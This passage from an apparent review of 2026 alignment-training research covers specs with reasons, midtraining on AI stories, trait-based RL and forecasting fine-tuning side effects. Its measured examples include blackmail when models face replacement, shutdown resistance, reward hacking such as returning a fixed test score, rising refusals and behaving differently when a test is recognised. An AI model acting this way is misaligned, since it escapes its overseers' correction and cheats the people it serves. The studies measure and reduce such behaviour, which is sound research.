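If documents work by conveying reasons, a spec that explains its rules should do better than one that only states them. Li and colleagues compared three specs built around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second explained the values behind each one, and the third, as long as the second, broke each rule into many more specific ones. Training used the same amount of data for each spec.

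Both longer specs led to less misbehaviour than the bare rules. They differed in how often models reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse. On Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations reduced policy misuse the most, but detailed rules also reduced it, so part of the benefit may come from describing the intended behaviour more fully.

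Demonstrations can also include the reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in tests like the one above. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant in a very similar situation declined to do anything unethical. This lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the transcripts with an extra instruction that made the assistant discuss its values and obligations, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant in the new transcripts made the same choices, but training on them lowered misbehaviour to about 3%.

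In a third dataset, the user rather than the assistant faced the dilemma and asked for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The dataset's quality depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without it, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

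Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less benefit from reasons when later training opposed the rules. They trained models on constitutions that gave different reasons, or none, for the same rules, and then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. All the models learned to break them, and the reasons made little difference. Their reasons were also thinner than Li and colleagues' explanations (one constitution derived every other rule from American interests), so the two results are compatible.

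### A few conflicting demonstrations

Real demonstrations contain mistakes, and some favour the wrong rule. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* examines the effect of such mistakes in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. The clerk could follow a charter that ranks crews by criteria other than cost, such as how few runs they have had that year, or it could pick the cheapest crew. Both rules led to the same choice in all 8,192 demonstrations.

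After training on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew in 90% of the cases where the rules conflicted. A second copy, trained on text about clerks who maximize profit, chose the cheapest crew in 92%. The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that contradicted the text each copy was trained on. With these replacements, the first copy chose the charter's crew only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time.

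This resembles the two-input network, where the weight penalty decides only between rules that fit the data equally well. Before the change, both rules fit every demonstration, and midtraining decided between them. Afterwards, always choosing the cheapest crew still fit all of the first model's demonstrations, but the charter did not fit 164 of them.

Conflicting demonstrations also increased misbehaviour in the agentic test, though midtraining still helped somewhat. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the spec, misbehaviour in midtrained Qwen2.5 models rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% in models without midtraining. When 20% did, it reached 67%, as high as before any of this training. Qwen3 was less sensitive, and its misbehaviour returned to its original level only when 80% of the demonstrations contradicted the spec.

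A developer could easily miss such a change. In conversation, the clerk model that had mostly stopped following the charter could still recite it, and endorsed it about as often as the model that followed it. Researchers at Google DeepMind saw a similar result in June 2026 when they used midtraining to teach Gemini 3 Flash a set of traits. Their early models got better at naming the traits but did not reliably show them.

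Principles that the demonstrations didn't illustrate were also hard to teach. In another version of the clerk experiment, the demonstrations clearly followed the charter but used only five of its seven clauses. Midtraining on documents about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53%. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. Some of the benefit of midtraining may come from these worked examples, which would make the method less useful for situations that nobody can illustrate.

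If bad demonstrations are unavoidable, first training the model on documents that explain them might limit how far the bad behavior generalizes. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave only in that mode. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice, with the token in every system prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. It still picked up harmless habits from the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German. However, the method did not work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family, and an ordinary inoculation prompt suppressed the risky advice better.

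### Stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

Another line of research uses documents that depict AI systems in general instead of explaining a spec. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves like the AIs in its training text. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and made about 1% of the text synthetic documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one version of the documents and badly in another.

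The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The researchers had written the documents around 2,671 of these and kept the other 1,503 separate to see whether the effect would carry over.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
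| Added documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Documents about aligned AIs had a large effect that carried over to the other questions, while documents about misaligned AIs had a small effect that did not. After further training on conversations and preferences, and with a prompt asking for a helpful and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. However, short questions with two options are weak evidence of how an agent would act, and the later training did not include reinforcement learning on reasoning.

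OpenAI tried to fill both gaps in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They midtrained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens) and a second on the same number about misaligned AIs. A third copy received no midtraining. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

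On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. That order did not hold in seven chat tests, which covered matters such as deceiving users and complying with OpenAI's spec. The two midtrained models behaved alike on five of these tests. The one midtrained on text about aligned AIs did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one midtrained on text about misaligned AIs did better on a set of difficult questions about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither kind of text. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three models' averages were statistically indistinguishable.

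OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more salient to a model and help it learn good behaviour from later training. Tice and colleagues were similarly surprised to find that, after later training, a model trained on documents about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often than one trained on ordinary text. Emergent misalignment shows that training a model to produce bad behaviour can make it behave badly elsewhere, but training it on descriptions of bad behaviour evidently need not have the same effect.

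### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues found a large improvement far from the training data, and OpenAI found almost none. Their experiments differed in nearly every respect.

| | Li and colleagues (agentic test) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the documents | A spec and the reasons behind it | AIs making good or bad choices |
| Amount | 41 million tokens | 340 million tokens |
| Model before midtraining | 32 billion parameters, already trained as an assistant | Size of o4-mini, pretrained only |
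| Next training | Demonstrations that follow the spec | Reasoning training without safety data |
| Tests | Agents that face replacement | Similar questions, varied chat tests, agent tests |

The most important difference is probably that OpenAI's models never trained on demonstrations of the behaviour the documents described. They therefore resemble Li and colleagues' midtraining-only control, which did much worse than midtraining combined with demonstrations. If so, the two results hardly conflict.

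Demonstrations of the principles are not always necessary. Kutasov and colleagues midtrained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, then trained them on a small set of ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Even 14 million tokens of stories alone reduced misbehaviour in their tests, which is evidence against the idea that OpenAI's documents failed simply because they were stories. The content could still matter, since many of Anthropic's stories narrated a character's reasoning and state of mind at length, while OpenAI's documents centred on a choice between two actions. The two companies' findings agree where their tests overlap, because blackmail is one of the few tests on which OpenAI's aligned documents helped.

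Reasoning training could have erased an earlier effect. In the clerk experiment, the charter documents raised a Gemma model's compliance by 34 points when the researchers taught it the task by imitation, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents did last through reinforcement learning. But their training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also taught, so the result does not show whether the benefits would last through months of training on mathematics and code.

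The tests also differ in how closely they match the documents. Li and colleagues' spec dealt with fear of termination, and their test threatened the model with termination, so it presented a familiar motive in new situations. Several of OpenAI's chat tests concerned everyday honesty and care for users, which stories about AIs in high-stakes situations may barely cover.

The amount of text is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI used about eight times as much, though it notes that even this may have been too little. Model size probably isn't decisive either. Google DeepMind found that midtraining improved Gemini 3 Flash on most of its safety tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which severely damaged the model's abilities. It credits the success partly to starting from a pretrained model and to rewriting the documents critically. A single negative result with one set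 of documents is therefore weak evidence against the method.

One experiment could separate the main explanations. Researchers would train copies of the same pretrained model on one of three kinds of document: a spec with reasons, stories about aligned AIs, or unrelated text of the same length. They would then train each version with and without demonstrations, and with and without reasoning training. Each of the twelve combinations would need several runs and the same near and distant tests.

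If the documents helped only when combined with demonstrations, whether or not reasoning training followed, the missing demonstrations would explain OpenAI's result. If the benefit appeared and then vanished during reasoning training, that training would explain it. If the spec helped where the stories did not, the content of the documents would matter most. If every method worked on blackmail tests and none worked on tests of everyday honesty, the disagreement would come mainly from the choice of tests. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* comes closest to this design, since it varies the documents, the demonstrations and the training method. However, it does so mostly in a simple invented world with one run per condition, and it never compares a spec with stories.

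## Adding beneficial-behaviour tasks to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may erase what a model learned from documents in midtraining. A developer can reduce that risk by including the auxiliary task in the reinforcement learning itself. A language model's reward is usually a grader's score for the model's answer. Proxies are common in reinforcement learning because of *reward hacking*, which means getting reward by exploiting flaws in how the grader measures success. For example, code that exploits flaws in the tests can get as much reward as code that works.

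Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested an auxiliary task of this kind at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They asked whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations improves behaviour in many others, which would be a benign counterpart to emergent misalignment.

### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The researchers wrote descriptions of fifteen traits and of twelve domains, including medicine, law, engineering and creative writing. Many of the traits concern safety, such as truthfulness, corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) and downside-aware planning (spotting hazards early and preferring reversible steps). A few are ordinary good qualities in an assistant, such as fitting a lot of practical help into a short answer. A language model then combined a trait with a domain to write a realistic conversation in which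 neither a generically helpful answer nor a refusal would be good enough. Each conversation came with a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the answer.

In one conversation, a user cannot find a study of turmeric and Crohn's disease that the assistant cited earlier. The rubric rewards retracting the claim and penalizes inventing another citation. In another, a director wants the status lights on a fleet of robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating the firmware of 620 robots, most of them busy. The rubric favours the least risky plan that works. An assistant that only wanted to please the user would not give the answer the rubric favours in either conversation, so both are disambiguating examples for the proxy of pleasing the user.

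The trait conversations replaced 5% of the standard reinforcement-learning data. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on standard data. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 on average and the trait-trained model scored 0.607. All seven scores rose. Corrigibility, for example, went from 0.264 to 0.468.

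### Gains on other evaluations

Because that improvement is on familiar data, Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for wider effects, using 53 evaluations that were not built from the trait dataset, including tests of deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average change across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, 30 gains and 3 losses were significant.

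In one reward-hacking example, a user asks for a better classifier of online attacks on people's identity and mentions that the tests check only for a high score. The baseline's suggestion is to make the evaluation function return a fixed high number, while the trait-trained model's is to train a real classifier and compute the score from its predictions.

Performance on the main tasks did not fall. The score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, and accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 71.5% to 76.2%. These gains are surprising because the change removed some of the standard training data. Perhaps a model that cheats less in training learns more real programming, but the gains may also come from chance variation between training runs, which the study's error bars don't cover because they reflect only the choice of test samples.

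A model might also behave well because it recognizes a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real use of OpenAI's products, which makes them harder to recognize. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real conversations may offer fewer chances to misbehave, so the gap does not prove that the model was reacting to tests. The 3.6-point gain is still the better guide to what users would notice.

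Refusals account for part of the improvement. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and its refusal rate in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusing can be the right response in such tests, but a model that refuses more often is not necessarily more honest when it does answer. The researchers therefore compared scores on cases where neither model refused, and found gains on 19 of 20 evaluations, averaging 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven of those 20 are the study's own trait tests, and the average gain on the other 13 is about 0.06. Scores barely changed on tests of deceptive reasoning (0.613 for the baseline and 0.610 for the trait-trained model) and scheming (0.549 and 0.551).

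### Separating the training domains from the test domains

The twelve domains include medicine and AI safety research, so the trait conversations may have covered some of the same topics as the evaluations. Two more training runs, each again with 5% trait data, checked for this.

The first run left out all conversations about health and science. The model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including some that use rubrics written by physicians. The second run was stricter and used trait data from health alone. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health.

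| Domains of the trait data | Evaluations | Improved | Significant gains | Significant losses | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 53, on many subjects | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 |
| Health only | 19, none on health | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 |

The two averages cover different evaluations, so they do not show that health data worked better than the full set. The largest gain the paper highlights for the health-only model was on impossible coding tasks, where a model has to cheat or admit failure. Its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. The rise from 84.0% to 87.7% on a set of general misalignment questions could be due to chance.

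In Askin and colleagues' experiments, misalignment spread more easily between topics than between kinds of task. Going from medical advice to programming changes both, which makes the coding result the most impressive in the study. It rules out the simplest explanation, that the model had practised on the same subjects, but the tasks may still overlap at a deeper level, since admitting that a citation cannot be verified resembles admitting that a program cannot be made to work. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this as part of their hypothesis, because they expect a few broad tendencies to govern many behaviours.

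### Traits, conversations or grading

The trait-trained model differed from the baseline in several ways. It was trained on realistic conversations full of conflicting pressures, a grader scored those conversations with detailed rubrics, and the rubrics rewarded particular traits. A comparison with the baseline alone cannot show which of these differences mattered.

To separate the effect of the conversations from that of the reward, another run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative evaluations, this model showed no significant improvement over the baseline, whereas the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The conversations were therefore not enough without the trait reward. The main result is also probably not due to an unusually poor baseline, because this second model trained without trait rewards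 scored about the same as the baseline.

The rubrics' contribution is less clear. The trait reward used criteria written for each conversation, while the replacement was generic, so the two rewards differed in specificity as well as in the behaviour they rewarded. Training with equally detailed rubrics that graded something neutral, such as clear organization, would separate these two effects. The study also did not include training on one trait at a time, so it does not show whether truthfulness alone would have produced most of the gains, or how training on one trait shifts others.

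### Hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Good behaviour is of limited use if a prompt can switch it off. Jagadeesh and colleagues began each conversation with an instruction telling the model to adopt a persona, such as one that gives misleading medical guidance, and measured the effect on five health and mental-health evaluations.

| Persona | Baseline | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
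| Bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Disallowed mental-health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical persona lowered the baseline's score by almost two thirds and the trait-trained model's by about a quarter. Both models responded about equally to the careful persona, so the trait-trained model had not simply become worse at following instructions. However, all five evaluations concern health, which was one of the training domains, so they do not show whether a model trained on health alone would resist a prompt to cheat at programming.

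The researchers also fine-tuned models on inaccurate and unsafe medical advice, much as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | -0.35 | -0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | -0.30 | -0.21 |
| General misalignment | -0.36 | -0.08 |
| Alignment questions | -0.46 | -0.07 |
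| Compliance with OpenAI's model spec | -0.27 | -0.16 |

The trait-trained model still learned to give bad medical advice, but its behaviour elsewhere deteriorated much less. A developer would want this pattern from stand-in alignment data, and in this case the protective training ended before the harmful training began.

But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, unlike the baseline in the rest of the study. Any long period of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change, with or without trait data. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that further work has to separate the effect of the trait data from that of reinforcement learning in general. The standard baseline already exists, so a follow-up could test this by giving it the same harmful fine-tuning. It would also help to ask the general questions in a format that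 resembles the bad medical advice, because Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only when the questions resembled the training data.

### Is there a general disposition?

The proposed explanation is that trait training strengthens a general disposition to behave well across many situations. If models differ in this disposition, those that do well on one alignment evaluation should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, but randomly shuffling the scores almost always gave an average below 0.03.

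They also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of evaluations that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. This first component explained 28.2% of the variance. That sounds like much more than a correlation of 0.107 would suggest, and some arithmetic helps to reconcile the two. If all pairs among n evaluations had the same correlation r, the first component would explain a share of

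(1 + (n - 1) · r) / n

With n = 33 and r = 0.107, this is about 13%. Having only 13 models inflates the figure, and even randomly shuffled scores gave 15% to 21%. The rest of the excess is consistent with uneven correlations, since some groups of evaluations correlate closely and others hardly at all. For instance, two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly with each other. There seems to be a common tendency among these models, but it leaves over 70% of the variance unexplained.

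*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), a broader survey, found much stronger correlations between behaviours. It scored 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, such as honesty under pressure and resistance to manipulation. The average correlation was 0.540, and the first component explained 60.2% of the variance, close to the 55% that the formula gives for a uniform correlation of that size. Self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not fit the pattern.

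Differences in method probably explain much of the contrast. Petrova and Burden used one benchmark and one judge throughout, which tends to make scores agree, and their models ranged from very good to poor. OpenAI used models from one company and evaluations from many sources. Capability also matters, because the survey's general factor correlated at 0.72 with a separate capability index, so about half of the factor's variation may reflect capability. In OpenAI's data, the first component still explained 28.8% of the variance after the researchers adjusted for capability, though the average correlation dropped to 0.063.

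Neither analysis can show that improving one behaviour improves another. Petrova and Burden point out that developers who work hard on honesty usually also work hard on safety, which alone would make the scores rise together. The health-only run is better evidence for a shared disposition because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect on other behaviours.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing account. It argues that misaligned models do not share a general direction of misalignment in their internal activity, and that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. Harmful answers were more likely when a prompt lay closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of -0.73 between distance and harm. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, the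 health-only model should have improved most on evaluations close to its health conversations. Its large gain on impossible coding tasks seems to count against this, but the baseline's low score there left a lot of room to improve, and prompts on different subjects can still be close together in a model's internal representation. Measuring those distances for the 19 evaluations would test the two accounts fairly directly.

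### Replication on open models

OpenAI did not release its training data. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien repeated the core experiments with public models and their own synthetic conversations. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, improved on trait tests in domains left out of training and on separate alignment benchmarks, and became more resistant to hostile personas. Two models from other families, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, showed much weaker effects.

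Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their conversations may not have been good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. The second reason would make the method less useful to developers whose models already behave well on such tests. The effect may also depend on something about OpenAI's models, since the clearest results so far all come from them. Samyani and Jozdien have published their code, data and trained models, so other groups can run the missing controls, including the neutral rubrics and harmful fine-tuning of a standard baseline.

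## Predicting generalization before training

Training on health conversations can make a model cheat less at programming, but Jagadeesh and colleagues had to train and test a model to find this out. A developer with dozens of candidate datasets would rather predict what each one will do. In 2026, several groups measured how well people, language models and simple statistical methods can predict this. The scores are hard to compare because the groups tested predictions of different things, and because some crude guesses do surprisingly well.

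### Naming a side effect

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to read a dataset and name a behaviour that training on it would cause outside its subject. The team built a benchmark of 6,575 small datasets for such tests, each containing about 150 requests and replies. Fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model on any one of them makes one of eight behaviours more common, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

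The researchers also trained five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the same behaviour became more common in all five. The side effects therefore depend largely on the data, so it makes sense to try to predict them from it.

Twenty-one machine-learning researchers took part in the prediction study, which used 64 of the datasets. For each dataset they read, they predicted which of the eight behaviours it would cause, choosing only one. Most datasets cause more than one behaviour, so the study counted any of them as correct, and a random guess was right half the time. The table also gives a stricter score, which counts only the behaviour that the dataset was built to produce.

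| Forecaster | Any behaviour the dataset causes | Only the behaviour it was built for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline for the more generous score. About 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown more often, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the behaviour a dataset was built for, it usually chose resisting shutdown, and most of its other correct answers came from that choice. The strict score is better evidence that the model could infer side effects from the data.

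The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and saw ten examples unless they asked for more, so a careful audit might do better. The datasets were also unusually hard, because the search that produced them favoured side effects that language models failed to predict. But everyone taking the test knew that each dataset had a side effect, which a developer looking at new data would not.

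### Forecasting whether a failure will appear

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, asked how likely fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset is to make a failure such as deception or sycophancy more common. Their benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, each answered with a probability, about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Some datasets contain a deliberate flaw, such as overconfident financial forecasts. Others are harmless, or mix flawed examples into ordinary chat data.

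The researchers measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose misaligned answers significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase exceeded the drift that harmless data cause in the same model. They tested the forecasters on 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets, all kept out of the forecasters' training data. The failure emerged in 22% of these cases.

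A forecaster that always said "no" would therefore be right 78% of the time. The main measure was AUROC, which the chemistry study called AUC, because it doesn't reward this strategy. AUROC is the probability that a case in which the failure emerged gets a higher forecast than one in which it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself, before fine-tuning | 0.448 |
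| Frontier models, prompted with a sample of the data | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 |
| How often each failure emerged in earlier runs | 0.713 |
| Frontier models, also shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Four signals combined | 0.801 |

Forecasts based only on how common each failure had been in earlier runs were better than those of every frontier model given only a prompt and a sample of the dataset.

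The best forecaster combines that base rate with three other signals. For the second, a language model inspects the dataset and reports any harmful patterns, and another model scores how coherently the data push toward the failure in question. The third signal, breadth, is the dataset's highest coherence score across all 16 failure modes. The fourth is how often the model chose the misaligned answer before fine-tuning. A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability p:

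ln(p / (1 - p)) = -1.97 + 0.96 · base rate - 0.50 · coherence + 2.40 · breadth - 0.19 · starting rate

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. When all four are average, p is about 12%. If breadth and coherence are both one standard deviation above average, p rises to about 48%.

Breadth has by far the largest weight because a dataset that causes one failure usually causes many. Breadth had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. If a dataset of deceptive journalism makes a model worse in general, the size of that effect may predict sycophancy better than any sign of sycophancy in the text.

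The forecaster depends on breadth less than the weight on breadth suggests. Breadth is the maximum of the coherence scores, and the two signals correlate at 0.97, so either can substitute for the other. Removing breadth and refitting the regression left AUROC essentially unchanged (0.809, compared with 0.797 for all four signals fitted in the same way). Removing both breadth and coherence lowered it to 0.736, and removing the base rate lowered it to 0.655.

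The base rate can't help compare datasets, though, because for a given failure mode it is the same for every dataset. When Chen and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each failure mode, the base rate alone scored 0.5 and the four signals together scored 0.79. This is the relevant comparison for a developer deciding which of several datasets is safer. When they compared failure modes within a single dataset, the four signals scored 0.84, but the base rate and starting rate scored the same without the other two. Reading the data therefore helps to show how hazardous a dataset is, but the ranking of failures within it comes mainly from how common each one was in earlier runs. The forecaster is weakest at predicting differences between models, because only the starting rate varies from one model to another.

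### Why one model scored so differently

GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time in the study by Ye and colleagues, but scored only 48.8% on a version of the forecasting benchmark balanced so that guessing would score 50%.

The tasks require different knowledge. A forecaster choosing from eight behaviours, at least one of which is certain to be correct, only has to know which is most likely. If it read a dataset of sycophantic business advice and correctly ranked sycophancy first, that would be enough for the first task. In the forecasting benchmark, it would also have to judge whether deception, hallucination and power-seeking will each increase by more than the model's usual drift. The answer is usually no, and knowing the most likely failure isn't enough to tell which other behaviours will exceed that threshold.

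Much of the missing knowledge comes from experience with earlier training runs. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the four signals, its AUROC rose to 0.785, close to the regression's, although its probabilities were less accurate. The multiple-choice study's generous scoring also rewarded one very common answer, and the model used a very high reasoning setting in that study. The study's 86% result is therefore no evidence that a prompted model can predict whether a dataset is safe to train on.

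### Filtering data by forecast

A forecast could also help a developer clean a dataset instead of rejecting it. Chen and colleagues gave their forecasting signals to a language model that removes flawed examples. A quarter of the examples in a test mixture were coding answers that were deliberately worse than the assistant could have given. The filter caught 21% of these with the signals and 2% without them. Part of the difference came from the prompt's wording, since the filter caught 9% without the signals when its prompt was more neutral.

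The benefit was much less clear on 1,000 examples of real chat data. Filtering reduced the misalignment added by fine-tuning on all four models, but by only 1.1 percentage points on one and less than 0.3 on the others. Deleting the same number of examples at random worked worse than filtering on two models but better on GPT-4.1. In long automated conversations with GPT-4.1, filtering lowered the average score for concerning behaviour by 0.04 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance.

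These data contained little misalignment to remove. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the examples with sycophantic advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another. Filtering by forecast may therefore be worthwhile when a developer already has reason to distrust the data.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) represents a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity and scores each training example by how strongly it pushes the model toward that trait. The versions of the method that need the least compute use only the model as it was before fine-tuning. On a set of real conversations, a model trained on just the 5% of examples that one such version rated safest followed instructions as well as a model trained on the full set, and gave fewer harmful answers. But these versions became less reliable when the training data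 and the test situations came from very different domains, which is when developers most need to predict a steering effect.

### An affinity matrix for values

Auxiliary data usually contain no obvious flaw, so a developer also has to predict how one good trait will affect others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding unnecessary padding. They trained separate copies of a model on each of 49 values and tested every copy on all 66. They did this with four base models, using both direct preference optimization and ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations.

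Each test scenario forced a choice between two actions, each favoured by a different value. If a is the model's score on a value before training and a′ is its score afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ - a) / (1 - a) if the score rises, and (a′ - a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives -0.5. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the average effect on the trained value was 0.33, and the average effect on other values, ignoring direction, was 0.18. Training on a single value therefore changed many others considerably.

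The resulting 49-by-66 table is a task-affinity matrix, like those showing which vision tasks help each other, except that the tasks are values. Each row is a source value and each column is a target value. The entries are more informative about steering than affinities calculated from the loss on familiar data, because the two values call for different actions in every scenario.

To predict the matrix before training, the researchers measured the similarity of each pair of values. One method compared written descriptions of the values. Another had the untrained model process replies that supported or opposed a value, took the difference in its average internal activity, and compared these differences between values. They then calculated the rank correlation between similarity and G, which is 1 if both put all pairs of values in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The best methods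 based on internal activity reached 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the descriptions, which suggests that training on one value can have little effect on another even when their descriptions are similar.

All these similarity scores are symmetric, so they miss any difference between the effect of honesty on tact and the effect of tact on honesty. To estimate how much this limits them, Liu and colleagues averaged the effects in the two directions for each pair and correlated the result with the original matrix. The correlation was 0.89, which they treat as the upper limit for any symmetric score.

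The ceiling makes effects in the two directions look more alike than they are, because each entry contributes half of its own average. If effects in the two directions correlate at r and vary equally, the ceiling is roughly √((1 + r) / 2). Unrelated directions would still give a ceiling of 0.71, and a ceiling of 0.89 implies that r is only about 0.58. A symmetric score can therefore rank pairs of values well overall and still get some pairs badly wrong. However, asymmetry can't explain most of the gap between 0.45 and a perfect score.

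Trial runs on a small model predict the effects much better. With the same training method, matrices from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 with those from models of about 30 billion, even across model families. Between the two training methods, the correlations were only 0.58 to 0.69, so the trial runs should use the method planned for the large model. Each candidate needs its own trial run, but these runs take much less compute than runs on the large model.

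Similarity between values also helped predict how well a model would keep to a set of values. The researchers trained models on 64 sets of six values, then inserted replies that violated those values into the models' conversations. Models were more likely to return to their values afterwards if those values had more similar internal representations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not reliably predict this.

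### Imitating training without doing it

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to imitate the effect of fine-tuning inside an untrained model. They ran the model on the training examples, averaged its internal activity at the end of each one, and added a multiple of that average to its activity while it answered test questions:

new activity = ordinary activity + α · average activity on the training data

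This method was used on datasets that teach a preference without mentioning it. Neither a keyword search nor a language model reading the datasets detected the preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite when asked.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
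| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

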